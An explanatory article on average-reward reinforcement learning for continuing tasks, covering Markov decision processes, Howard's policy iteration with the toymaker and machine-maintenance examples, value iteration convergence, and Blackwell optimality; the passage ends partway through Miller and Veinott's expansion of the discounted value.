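# Average-reward reinforcement learning for continuing tasks: the criterion, its origins in dynamic programming, and the order of expectation and time limit

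## Decision problems that never end

Average-reward reinforcement learning deals with decision problems that have no last step. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward, a number it receives at every step. A game of chess ends, so its rewards add up to a finite score. A heating system or a queue of customers goes on indefinitely, so the sum of rewards can grow without limit. The average-reward criterion scores behaviour by its long-run reward per step. Howard studied this criterion in dynamic programming in 1960, decades before the learning algorithms. Dynamic programming is the mathematics of finding the best sequence of decisions when all the probabilities are known.

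Researchers call a task that never ends *continuing* and a task that ends *episodic*. A small change in the rules is often the only difference. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022), an agent searches a 40-metre square for a mailbox, and the task ends when it finds the mailbox or after 150 steps. In the paper's other version, the mailbox vanishes when the agent finds it, a new one appears at a random spot, and the search continues forever.

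The terminology can mislead. That paper calls the endless version a "continuous task", as does O'Reilly's textbook page *Episodic and continuous tasks*. In titles like these, "continuous" means "continuing" and does not refer to continuous states or actions, such as a steering angle that can take any value between two limits. A continuing task can have as few as one state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, prefers "continual task", but *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting* (Naik, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) uses "continual" only for learning in a world that keeps changing, whether or not the task ends.

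### States, actions and the Markov property

Van der Wal (2010), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, gives the example of a machine that its owner inspects once a week. The states of the problem are the machine's four possible conditions, Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor. An Excellent machine is still Excellent a week later with probability 0.8 and otherwise Good. A Good machine turns Fair with probability 0.3, a Fair one turns Poor with probability 0.4, and a Poor machine stays Poor. Running the machine costs 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 a week in those four states respectively. In each of the three worn states, the owner's possible actions are to keep the machine or trade it for a new one, which costs 5,000 if the old machine is Good, 6,000 if Fair and 8,000 if Poor. Costs count as negative rewards.

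States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A Fair machine has a 0.4 chance of turning Poor this week whether it became Fair last Monday or half a year ago. If real machines do not behave this way, the usual remedy is to add information to the state, for example by making "Fair for three weeks" a separate state.

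A queueing problem also shows what a state has to contain. In *Access control*, from the C-suite collection of continuing test problems, customers of four priorities arrive at a system with ten servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. An accepted customer brings a reward equal to the priority and occupies a server, which becomes free again with probability 0.06 per step. The state is the number of busy servers together with the priority of the next customer, which gives 11 × 4 = 44 combinations. Accepting a low-priority customer brings an immediate reward but occupies a server for about 17 steps on average, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many servers are free.

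A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is *stationary* if the choice depends only on the current state and not on the date. Van der Wal's owner will get a much better type of machine in twelve weeks, so a stationary policy is a poor fit. With twelve weeks to go, trading in a Poor machine pays for itself. With one week to go, it would cost 8,000 and save only 1,900 in running costs. Without an end date, the future looks the same from every week in which the machine is Poor, so the owner has no reason to act differently in different Poor weeks. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, recall from the classical theory that considering only stationary policies loses nothing in finite problems under the commonly used expected-reward criteria. The owner has two choices in each of three states, so there are eight stationary policies to compare.

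### Why the total fails, and two repairs

Total reward can fail to rank policies on an endless task because the sum can be infinite for all of them. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the example of a reward of +1 at every step, which has an infinite sum. A reward of +2 at every step is better, but its sum is also infinite. In the maintenance problem, all eight policies have an infinite total cost, including the one that runs a wreck forever.

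*Discounting* is the more popular fix. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights shrink fast enough to make the sum finite, so a constant reward of r per step adds up to r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the two streams are worth 100 and 200, and the better one is preferred. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Van der Wal suggests that someone who makes weekly decisions and cares 25 percent less about next year than about this year might set γ⁵² = 0.75, which gives γ of roughly 0.9945.

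Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list the main cases in which the problem itself determines γ. If rewards are money, γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step. If an outside event, such as someone switching off a robot, ends the process with probability 1 − γ at each step, the expected undiscounted total up to that moment equals the expected discounted total over an endless run. This equality is only approximate if the agent's actions affect when the process ends. Where neither case applies, the designer has to make up a value for γ.

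*Averaging* needs no such number. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The average reward of a policy π from a starting state s is

g(π, s) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) · E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T ],

where E stands for the expected value, the mean over everything chance might do when the agent starts in s and follows π. In words: take the expected total over T steps, divide by T, and see what the quotient approaches as T grows. The streams of 1 and 2 score 1 and 2. Every step has the same weight, however distant. The usual name for g is the *gain*, and Howard's method for computing it comes with a companion quantity, the bias, which measures the head start that one starting state has over another.

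For the maintenance problem the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Assume that a trade takes place at the inspection, so that the new machine already does that week's work at a cost of 100. A new machine spends on average 1/0.2 = 5 weeks in Excellent, then 1/0.3 = 3.3 weeks in Good and 1/0.4 = 2.5 weeks in Fair. Divide the cost of one full cycle, from trade to trade, by its length:

| Policy | Weeks per cycle | Cost per cycle | Average cost per week |
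|---|---|---|---|
| Never trade | no cycle | no cycle | 2,000 |
| Trade when Poor | 10.8 | 12,667 | 1,169 |
| Trade when Fair or worse | 8.3 | 8,167 | 980 |
| Trade when Good or worse | 5 | 5,500 | 1,100 |

Trading at Fair gives the best average, 980. But temporary gains and losses don't affect the average. An owner who wastes a million in the first year and then always trades at Fair has the same average, because a million divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

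Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, give the standard result that the limit of the average reward exists for every stationary policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions. It may not exist for a policy that changes with time. For example, if a policy collects a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for the next ten, 1 for the next hundred, 0 for the next thousand and so on, its running average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91 and has no limit.

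### Where a policy ends up

Once the owner has fixed a stationary policy, the states form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Where this chain ends up determines the long-run average. A state is *recurrent* if the chain, having visited it, is certain to return, and so returns again and again. It is *transient* if there is some chance of never returning, in which case the visits eventually stop. If the owner never trades, Poor is recurrent and the other three states are transient. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and in which it can get from any state to any other.

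If the chain has a single recurrent class, the average reward is the same from every starting state. It is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by the long-run share of time the chain spends in each. Under the policy of trading at Fair or worse, the machine is Excellent at 48 percent of inspections, Good at 40 percent and Fair at 12 percent. A Fair week costs 6,100, including the trade, so the average weekly cost is 0.48 × 100 + 0.40 × 500 + 0.12 × 6,100 = 980, as before.

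With two recurrent classes, the long-run average can depend on the starting state. Consider a policy of trading in Good machines but leaving Poor ones running. An owner who starts with a new machine will only ever have Excellent or Good machines and pays an average of 1,100 a week, while one who starts with a Poor machine pays 2,000 a week forever. Much of the theory of average reward consists of conditions that rule out this dependence or limit its effects, and these conditions appear by name in almost every theorem.

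The strictest common condition is that the problem be *recurrent*, meaning that all states form a single recurrent class under every stationary policy. The looser *unichain* condition also requires a single recurrent class under every stationary policy, but allows transient states. For example, a problem is unichain but not recurrent if an agent in room A can stay or walk to room B, and an agent in B can only return to A. Always staying in A makes A the only recurrent class and B transient, while always walking puts both rooms in one recurrent class. Because every stationary policy has only one recurrent class, its average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

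If the agent can also stay in B, the policy "stay wherever you are" has two recurrent classes, one per room, so the problem is no longer unichain. It is still *communicating*, which means that for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. If the reward is 1 per step in A and 2 in B, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, which averages 2 from either room. The best achievable average doesn't depend on the starting state, although the averages of individual policies may. The maintenance problem is also communicating, since an owner can reach any worn state by waiting and leave it by trading.

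The two definitions differ in one word, "every" policy versus "some" policy, and *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses this difference to argue that the unichain condition is too strict. If two separate unichain problems are joined by one action that leads from the first to the second and another that leads back, the combined problem is generally no longer unichain. The two rooms are the smallest example.

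To get a *weakly communicating* problem, add a third room C whose doors all lead to A, with no doors leading into C. C is transient under every policy, because a run that starts there leaves after one step and never returns. The best average is therefore still the same from all three rooms. Bather introduced the communicating condition in 1973 and Platzman the weaker one in 1977, according to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Every unichain problem is also weakly communicating.

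If a problem is not weakly communicating, a mistake can be permanent. Yu and Heidt mention a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back up. Suppose it has two states, top and bottom, with a reward of 2 per step at the top and 1 at the bottom, and at the top it can stay or go down. The best average is 2 from the top and 1 from the bottom, so going down lowers its reward by 1 per step forever. In a weakly communicating problem, any mistake can be undone, at least as far as the long-run average goes. Yu and Heidt regard essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions as one of the harder problems that are not weakly communicating.

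Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, is less concerned about state spaces made up of separate regions with no passage between them. He argues that a learning algorithm would optimise for the region it found itself in, and that the only difficulty is defining an optimal policy. That is reasonable when the agent never chooses between regions, but it doesn't apply to the robot at the top of the slope, whose own decision determines which region it will stay in.

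We can tell these cases apart mechanically by letting the agent choose every available action with positive probability and looking at the resulting chain. If the chain has one recurrent class and no transient states, the problem is communicating. If it has one recurrent class and some transient states, the problem is weakly communicating only if those states are transient under all other policies too. The slope example shows why this extra check is necessary. A robot that moves at random eventually slides down, so its chain has a single recurrent class, the bottom, but a more careful robot could stay at the top forever.

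The remaining term, *multichain*, has two meanings. Strictly, a problem is multichain if some stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes, so the two-room example with staying allowed is both communicating and multichain. In looser use, the word covers any finite problem. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for instance, lists unichain problems as a subset of weakly communicating ones, and those as a subset of multichain ones, which is true only in the loose sense.

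### Chains that go round in circles

The average reward can converge even when the expected reward at step t does not. For example, a chain might cycle through states 1, 2 and 3 in order, with a reward of 3 on leaving state 1 and 0 otherwise. Starting from state 1, the rewards are 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, and so on, so the expected reward at step t never converges. After T steps the total is between T and T + 2, so the average reward per step is between 1 and 1 + 2/T and converges to 1. Starting from another state shifts the pattern but doesn't change the limit.

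The ring is *periodic*. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which a return is possible, here 3, 6, 9 and so on, so the period is 3. If the agent sometimes paused in state 1 for a step, returns could take 3 or 4 steps, so the period would be 1 and the chain would be *aperiodic*. In an aperiodic chain, the probability of being in a given state at step T approaches a limit as T grows. In a periodic chain, this probability may keep oscillating, but the share of time spent in the state up to step T still converges in every finite chain, because dividing the running total by T smooths out any cycle of fixed length. Dewanto and colleagues define the gain through this time-averaged limit.

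Periodicity also makes the word "ergodic" ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, an ergodic class of states is usually one that is recurrent and aperiodic, which excludes the ring. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics the word comes from, does not require aperiodicity, so the ring is ergodic by its definition.

Nothing on the ring is random, so each start allows only one run, and the expectation in the formula for g changes nothing. When there is randomness, the order of expectation and limit can matter. For each T, the formula averages the total reward over all possible runs, and only then does it take the limit as T grows. An agent gets one run, so the only long-run average it could observe is the limit along that run, which can differ from the formula's value. Suppose a coin toss at the first step decides whether the agent receives 0 at every later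 step or 2 at every later step. The formula gives 1, but each run averages either 0 or 2. In an ergodic reward process, almost every run has the average that the formula gives. This raises the questions of which decision problems have this property, and what an agent that runs only once should maximise in a problem that lacks it.

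## Howard's method: average reward and relative values

In 1957 Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, published an algorithm later called value iteration. It finds the best decisions with one step left, uses that answer to find the best decisions with two steps left, and so on. In the same year Dean Gillette studied long-run average payoffs in two-player games that never stop. Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) gave a direct way to compute the policy with the best average reward. His method solves a set of linear equations to evaluate a policy, uses the solution to find a better one, and repeats until no change helps.

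The book grew out of Howard's doctoral thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958). As Howard (2002) recalled, the thesis began with a problem at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which wanted a better policy for mailing catalogues to its customers. His model had about 50 states and one transition per season, and the reward was the profit from a transition minus the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer produced a policy that was predicted to raise profit by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Sears adopted the policy, and the results closely matched the prediction. The work led Howard to suspect that he could find the best policy directly, and he worked out how in about six months. Bellman had already published ideas about improving policies step by step, but Howard did not know of them, although he thought his adviser might have. The Sears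 work was proprietary, so the book could use only artificial examples.

### Gain and bias of a fixed policy

Take a stationary policy with a single recurrent class, so that its gain g is the same from every starting state. The starting state still affects the total reward. Let V_n(s) be the expected total over n steps when the agent starts in s. For large n,

V_n(s) ≈ n·g + h(s).

The number h(s) is the *bias*, the lasting advantage of starting in s. It equals the expected total excess of reward over the gain, (R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + …. On a periodic chain this sum keeps oscillating, so the definition uses the average of its partial sums. The ring with rewards 3, 0, 0 has a gain of 1, and from state 1 the partial sums are 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, so the bias of state 1 is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for state 2 and 0 for state 3.

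Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, derives an equation for g and h by substitution, for a more general process in which the time between transitions varies. With steps of equal length the argument is short. The total over n + 1 steps is the first reward plus the total over n steps from wherever the process goes next:

V_{n+1}(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s) V_n(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy, p(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Now replace V_n by n·g + h on both sides. The term n·g appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the *evaluation equation*:

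g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s) h(s′).

A state with a poor immediate reward can still have a high h if it tends to lead to good states.

There is one such equation per state, but one more unknown than there are states, because g is also unknown. If some h solves the equations, so does h + c for any constant c, since the probabilities add up to 1 and c appears on both sides. The equations therefore determine g and the differences between the values of h, but not their overall level. Howard set one of the values to zero and solved for the rest. The resulting values of h are *relative values*, which equal the bias up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the choice of actions. The bias itself is the solution whose average is zero when each state is weighted by its long-run share of time, and van der Wal proves that there is only one such solution.

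### The toymaker

The best-known example in Howard's book is a toymaker whose current toy either sells well (state 1) or doesn't (state 2). In state 1 he can pay for advertising, which makes the toy more likely to stay popular. In state 2 he can pay for research, which makes him more likely to find a popular toy.

| State | Action | Expected reward | Chance of state 1 next | Chance of state 2 next |
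|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No advertising | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Advertising | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | No research | −3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Research | −5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Begin with the policy that has the best immediate reward in each state, no advertising and no research. Its evaluation equations are

g + h(1) = 6 + 0.5 h(1) + 0.5 h(2),
g + h(2) = −3 + 0.4 h(1) + 0.6 h(2).

With h(2) = 0 the equations become g + 0.5 h(1) = 6 and g = −3 + 0.4 h(1). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.9 h(1) = 9, so h(1) = 10 and g = 1. The toymaker earns 1 per step on average, and starting with a popular toy is worth 10 more in total than starting with an unpopular one.

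The improvement step scores each action by its immediate reward plus the expected relative value of the next state. In state 1, no advertising scores 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 and advertising scores 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. In state 2, no research scores −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1 and research scores −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2. The policy should therefore switch to advertising in state 1 and research in state 2.

For the new policy, the equations with h(2) = 0 are g + 0.2 h(1) = 4 and g = −5 + 0.7 h(1), which give h(1) = 10 and g = 2. The difference between the states is again 10, so all four scores are the same as before, the next improvement step changes nothing, and the method stops. The toymaker should advertise and do research, although both actions lower the immediate reward.

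A solution sheet from MIT (2015) uses the same numbers and gives the gains of all four policies: 1 for doing neither, 17/12 for research alone, 5/3 for advertising alone and 2 for both. Howard's method evaluated two of the four. Evaluating all four would have been easy here, but with 50 states and two actions in each there are about 10¹⁵ policies, too many to evaluate one by one.

### Policy iteration

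The general algorithm, *policy iteration*, starts from any policy and works as follows.

1. Evaluate the policy: set one relative value to zero and solve the evaluation equations for g and h.
2. Improve it: in every state s, choose the action a with the highest score r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′), and keep the current action if it is among the best.
3. If no action has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the new policy.

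Each round improves on the policy as judged by the *old* policy's relative values, so it takes an argument to show that the gain cannot fall. Van der Wal's proof is short. By the evaluation equation, the old action in state s scores g + h(s). Let Δ(s) be the amount by which the new action scores higher, which is never negative. With r′ and p′ for the new policy,

r′(s) + Σ p′(s′|s) h(s′) = g + h(s) + Δ(s).

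Multiply each state's equation by the long-run share of time that the new policy spends in that state, and add up the results. The first term on the left becomes the new gain g′. What remains on the left is the average of h over the next state, and on the right there is the average of h over the current state. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so these two averages are equal and cancel. The result is

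g′ = g + Σ share′(s) Δ(s),

where share′(s) is the new policy's share of time in s. In the toymaker's improvement step Δ was 1 in both states, so the gain had to rise by exactly 1.

The same formula applies to the machine owner's problem, where the gains are unequal. Values here are costs, so lower is better. The starting policy is never to trade, which costs 2,000 a week. With the Poor machine's relative value set to 0, the others are −2,500 for Fair, −7,500 for Good and −17,000 for Excellent. An owner who starts with an Excellent machine can therefore expect to pay 17,000 less in total than one who starts with a Poor one. Trade-in prices of 5,000 to 8,000 are low compared with such differences, so the improvement step recommends trading in all three worn states, a policy that costs 1,100 a week.

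In the second round, the owner switches to keeping a Good machine, because keeping it scores 5,800 and trading it in scores 6,100. Trading remains better for Fair and Poor machines. The switch saves 300 in each Good week, and 40 percent of weeks are Good under the new policy, so the average cost falls by 0.40 × 300 = 120 to 980. The third round changes nothing, because a Good machine is now 4,400 worse than an Excellent one and a trade costs 5,000. The method evaluated three of the eight possible policies.

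When policy iteration stops, no action in any state scores higher than the current one. Every other policy then has Δ(s) ≤ 0 in every state, so its gain cannot be higher, by the same averaging argument. The method must stop because there are finitely many policies and none repeats. If the only improvements are in states that are transient under the new policy, the gain stays the same, because the long-run share of time spent in those states is zero. Van der Wal shows that the bias then rises in at least one state and falls in none. The algorithm should therefore keep the current action in a tie; otherwise it can cycle forever among equally good policies.

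The proof assumes that each policy's gain is the same from every starting state. McGraw-Hill's textbook supplement *A Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2021) makes the stronger assumption that the process can eventually get from any state to any other. The method looks for the best gain, but two policies can have the same gain even if one earns much more at the start. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell considered the undiscounted problem substantially harder than the discounted one and treated it as a limiting case of discounting.

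### The optimality equations

At the policy where the method stops, the chosen action has the highest score in every state. The gain and relative values therefore satisfy the *optimality equation*

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) }.

Conversely, if a number g and values h satisfy the equation in every state, then g is the best achievable average reward, and any policy that picks a maximising action in each state attains it. One equation per state is also enough in weakly communicating problems, because the best average there doesn't depend on the starting state.

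The values h are less well determined here than for a single policy. Yu and Heidt note that they need not be unique up to a constant, even in a communicating problem. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and the agent earns 2 for staying in either room and 0 for walking to the other. The best average is 2, and the equation for room A is 2 + h(A) = max{2 + h(A), h(B)}, which holds whenever h(B) is at most 2 above h(A). By symmetry, any difference between h(A) and h(B) from −2 to 2 is a solution. The equations don't fix this difference because the agent can stay in either room forever and earn the best average.

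If the best average depends on the starting state, the single equation has no solution. For example, suppose the robot on the slope, whose best average is 2 from the top and 1 from the bottom, also gets a one-off reward of 100 for going down. At the bottom, the equation gives g = 1. At the top, the robot can stay and earn 2, so 1 + h(top) would have to be at least 2 + h(top), which is impossible.

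Multichain problems of this kind need a gain g(s) for each state and two nested equations:

g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a in A*(s) of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) }.

Here A*(s) is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the equation for g(s). That equation rules out any action that lowers the achievable long-run average. At the top of the slope, staying leads to a state with gain 2 and going down leads to a state with gain 1, so only staying remains. The equation for h then compares rewards and relative values among the remaining actions. Without this restriction, the robot could wrongly choose to go down, because if h is 0 in both states, which is a valid solution, going down scores 100 and staying scores only 2.

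When the gain is the same everywhere, every action attains the maximum in the equation for g, and the pair reduces to the single optimality equation. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) uses another version, in which both maxima run over all actions but a single policy must attain both. For the robot, this requires h(top) to be at least 98 higher than h(bottom), enough to offset the one-off 100. Policy iteration extends to multichain problems similarly, by comparing actions on the expected gain of the next state and using relative values only to break ties.

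### Value iteration

Value iteration avoids solving linear equations. It starts from any values V₀, for example zeros, and repeats

V_{n+1}(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) V_n(s′) }.

With zeros at the start, V_n(s) is the best expected total reward over n steps. For the toymaker:

| Steps n | V_n(1) | V_n(2) | Increase in state 1 | Increase in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
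| 2 | 8.2 | −1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.22 | 0.23 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 12.222 | 2.223 | 2.002 | 1.993 |

The best choice with one step left is to save the money and neither advertise nor do research, but with two or more steps left it is to do both. The values soon grow by about 2 per step, which is the best gain. The difference between the two states' values goes from 9 to 9.9, 9.99 and 9.999, approaching the relative value of 10.

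The increases also show when to stop. In problems where the gain doesn't depend on the starting state, both the best gain and the gain of the policy that picks the maximising actions lie between the smallest and the largest increase over all states. After three steps, the toymaker knows that his current policy earns between 1.93 and 2.02 per step and that no policy earns more than 2.02.

Van der Wal gives a larger example, with an inventory of up to seven items. Each week the shop can order a batch of five for a fixed cost of 20. It pays 1 for every item left over at the end of the week and 10 for every item it cannot deliver, and weekly demand is between zero and three items. The best rule is to order only when the shelf is empty, at an average cost of 6.83 a week. Value iteration found this rule in the third iteration, when the largest and smallest increases still differed by 7.2, but it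 took 20 iterations to bring that difference down to 0.001. It often finds the best policy well before the bounds are tight enough to show that the policy is best.

The values grow forever, which is inconvenient in practice. White's *relative value iteration*, from 1963, subtracts the same number from all states after each update, for example the new value of a fixed reference state. This doesn't change which action is best. With state 2 as the reference, the toymaker's value for state 1 goes 9, 9.9, 9.99 and the subtracted numbers go −3, 1.3, 1.93, 1.993. The values converge to the relative values and the subtracted numbers to the gain. Several later learning algorithms for average reward build on this method.

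Both versions fail on periodic chains. On the ring with rewards 3, 0, 0, value iteration from zeros gives (3, 0, 0), then (3, 0, 3), then (3, 3, 3), and then repeats this pattern with 3 added. Each step raises one state's value by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, so the bounds on the gain stay at 0 and 3. Relative to state 3, the values cycle through (3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The algorithm never reaches the correct relative values, (1, −1, 0), which are the average over one cycle.

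The standard fix is to make the process lazy. At every step, a coin toss decides whether it moves as usual or stays where it is, and the reward is the same either way. The long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't change, so every policy has the same gain as before. Because the process can now stay in the same state, it is aperiodic. It also moves half as often, so differences between states last twice as long and the relative values double. On the ring, relative value iteration then converges to (2, −2, 0), and halving this gives the correct relative values.

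Laziness doesn't help if the best gain depends on the starting state. The robot's value eventually grows by 2 per step at the top and by 1 at the bottom, so the gap between the largest and smallest increases never closes and the stopping rule never applies. Van der Wal calls problems with more than one recurrent chain merely theoretical, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and Heidt's examples of slopes and irreversible damage. The average V_n(s)/n still converges to the best gain from each state, but Lee and Ryu point out that this doesn't guarantee that value iteration's policies become optimal.

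### How fast value iteration converges

On the toymaker problem, the error in the difference between the two states' values shrinks by a factor of ten at each step. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree on whether to expect such geometric convergence in general.

Lee and Ryu measure the error as the largest difference, over all states, between the one-step increase and the best gain. They prove that for any number of steps k, there is a problem on which this error is still at least 1/(k + 1) times the initial distance from the correct relative values. This holds for value iteration and a wide family of related methods, even on problems with a single action. They also give a method, *anchored value iteration*, whose error is within a factor of eight of this lower bound in weakly communicating problems. It mixes the starting values back into each update with a weight of 2/(k + 2), and it needs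 no assumption about periodicity. They conclude that the natural convergence rate for average-reward problems is of order 1/k, in contrast to γ^k for discounted ones.

Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, began with an experiment that doesn't fit this picture. They built a nine-state problem with three "heaven" states with reward 1, three "purgatory" states with reward 0 and three "hell" states with reward −1, and ran value iteration with discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999. They measured the error by its *span*, the difference between its largest and smallest entries. The span fell geometrically even as the discount factor approached 1, and it did the same on a randomly generated ten-state problem. They then proved that if there is a unique optimal policy, and its chain is aperiodic with a single recurrent class, the span of the error shrinks by at least a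 fixed factor every n² steps, where n is the number of states.

Both results are correct, and Mustafin and colleagues explain why they are compatible. The hard problems in Lee and Ryu's proof have more states than the algorithm has taken steps. Value iteration passes information along by one transition per step, so in a corridor of 1,000 rooms with a reward at the far end, the value of the first room is still unaffected by that reward after 500 steps. The geometric guarantee only takes effect after n² steps. The two results also measure error differently. The span ignores any error that is the same in all states, so it can fall much faster than the largest error, and it is enough for judging how good a policy is.

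Both papers credit Federgruen, Schweitzer and van der Wal with earlier versions of the geometric convergence result, for unichain problems, from around 1980. Mustafin and colleagues mainly add a condition that concerns only the optimal policy, not every policy. The guaranteed factor can be very close to 1. In a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.001 per step, the error shrinks by only 0.2 percent per step. With a million states, n² steps is 10¹², far more than anyone would run. The 1/k bound is probably the better guide for problems that are large relative to the computing budget, while a small problem like the toymaker's will usually show the geometric rate almost at once.

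### Linear programming

Another way to find the best average is to treat the long-run shares of time as the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the share of steps in which the process is in state s and the agent chooses a. The agent maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to three conditions: the process enters each state as often as it leaves it, the shares add up to 1, and none is negative. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. For the toymaker, the solution is 7/9 for advertising in state 1 and 2/9 for research in state 2, which gives 7/9 × 4 − 2/9 × 5 = 2. Van der Wal shows that when all states form a single recurrent class under every policy, the gain and relative values are the multipliers on the constraints. In that case, policy iteration is a version of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programmes, that can change the action in many states at once. Unlike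 policy iteration and value iteration, the linear programme can handle extra constraints. Suppose that the toymaker can do research in at most 10 percent of all steps. His best policy is to always advertise a popular toy and, when the toy is unpopular, to do research at random about 35 percent of the time. His average is then 1.82.

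## Blackwell and Veinott: choosing among policies with equal averages

A one-off reward or loss doesn't change the average reward, as with the machine owner's wasted million. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 0 at the first step, then receives 1 at every later step. Its total after T steps is T + 9 or T − 1, so both choices have a gain of 1, and a method that compares only gains ranks them equally.

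Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the average reward "underselective" for this reason. They give the example of a warehouse manager who restocks to an upper level whenever the inventory falls below a lower one. Several pairs of levels may give the best long-run average, so the manager can't use the average to choose among them.

### Blackwell's limit of discounted problems

In a 1962 paper, Blackwell broke such ties by bringing back the discount factor γ. With discounting, the two choices above are worth 10 + γ/(1 − γ) and γ/(1 − γ), which differ by 10 for every γ. In most problems the best policy depends on γ, so he studied what happens as γ approaches 1.

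Blackwell used two notions of optimality. A policy is now called *Blackwell optimal* if, for some threshold γ₀ < 1, it has the highest discounted value from every starting state for all γ between γ₀ and 1. A policy is nearly optimal, which is a weaker condition, if the gap between its discounted value and the best possible value goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

Howard's toymaker shows how the best policy changes with γ. He can advertise when his toy is popular and do research when it is unpopular. Either one costs him 2 now and raises the chance of having a popular toy next time by 0.3, so it is worthwhile if 0.3 × γ × (the difference in value between a popular and an unpopular toy) is more than 2. This difference is 9/(1 − 0.1γ) whether he does both or neither. He should therefore do neither when γ is below 20/29, or about 0.69, and both when it is above. Doing both is Blackwell optimal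 because it is best for every γ close enough to 1.

Blackwell proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes this result as a split of the range of γ from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The toymaker problem has two such intervals.

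The lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* contain a short proof. For a stationary policy with transition matrix P and expected rewards r, the discounted values are

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of this inverse is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero for only finitely many. With n states the numerator has degree at most 2n − 1, so two policies can change places at most 2n − 1 times in each state. There are finitely many policies and states, so there is a last change somewhere below 1. For every γ, some stationary policy is optimal from all states. Beyond the last change the ranking is fixed, and the same policy stays optimal all the way to 1.

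The argument shows only that γ₀ exists, and γ₀ can be extremely close to 1. It also doesn't give a practical way to find the policy. According to Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* (1974), Blackwell had an algorithm for nearly optimal policies that worked in special cases, and Veinott generalised it. Miller and Veinott then found an algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies in 1969, based on a formula for the discounted value when γ is close to 1.

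### The discounted value near γ = 1

Take a stationary policy with gain g, and split each reward into g and the excess over g. The discounted sum of the constant part is g/(1 − γ). The remaining part is (R₁ − g) + γ(R₂ − g) + γ²(R₃ − g) + …, and as γ approaches 1, its expected value approaches the bias h(s). This is also true on periodic chains. Therefore

V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

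For the toymaker who advertises and does research, g is 2 and the bias is 2.22 with a popular toy and −7.78 with an unpopular one. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms, g/(1 − γ) and the bias, add up to 202.22 and 192.22. The exact discounted values are 202.22 and 192.23.

If we multiply the formula by 1 − γ and let γ approach 1, only the gain remains. A policy with the highest discounted value for all γ near 1 must therefore also have the highest gain. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that any advance in computing Blackwell-optimal policies is also an advance in computing average-optimal ones.

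Miller and Veinott worked out the vanishing terms. They used the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to 1. For small enough ρ,

V = (1 + ρ) · [ g/ρ + h + ρ·y₁ + ρ²·y₂ + … ].

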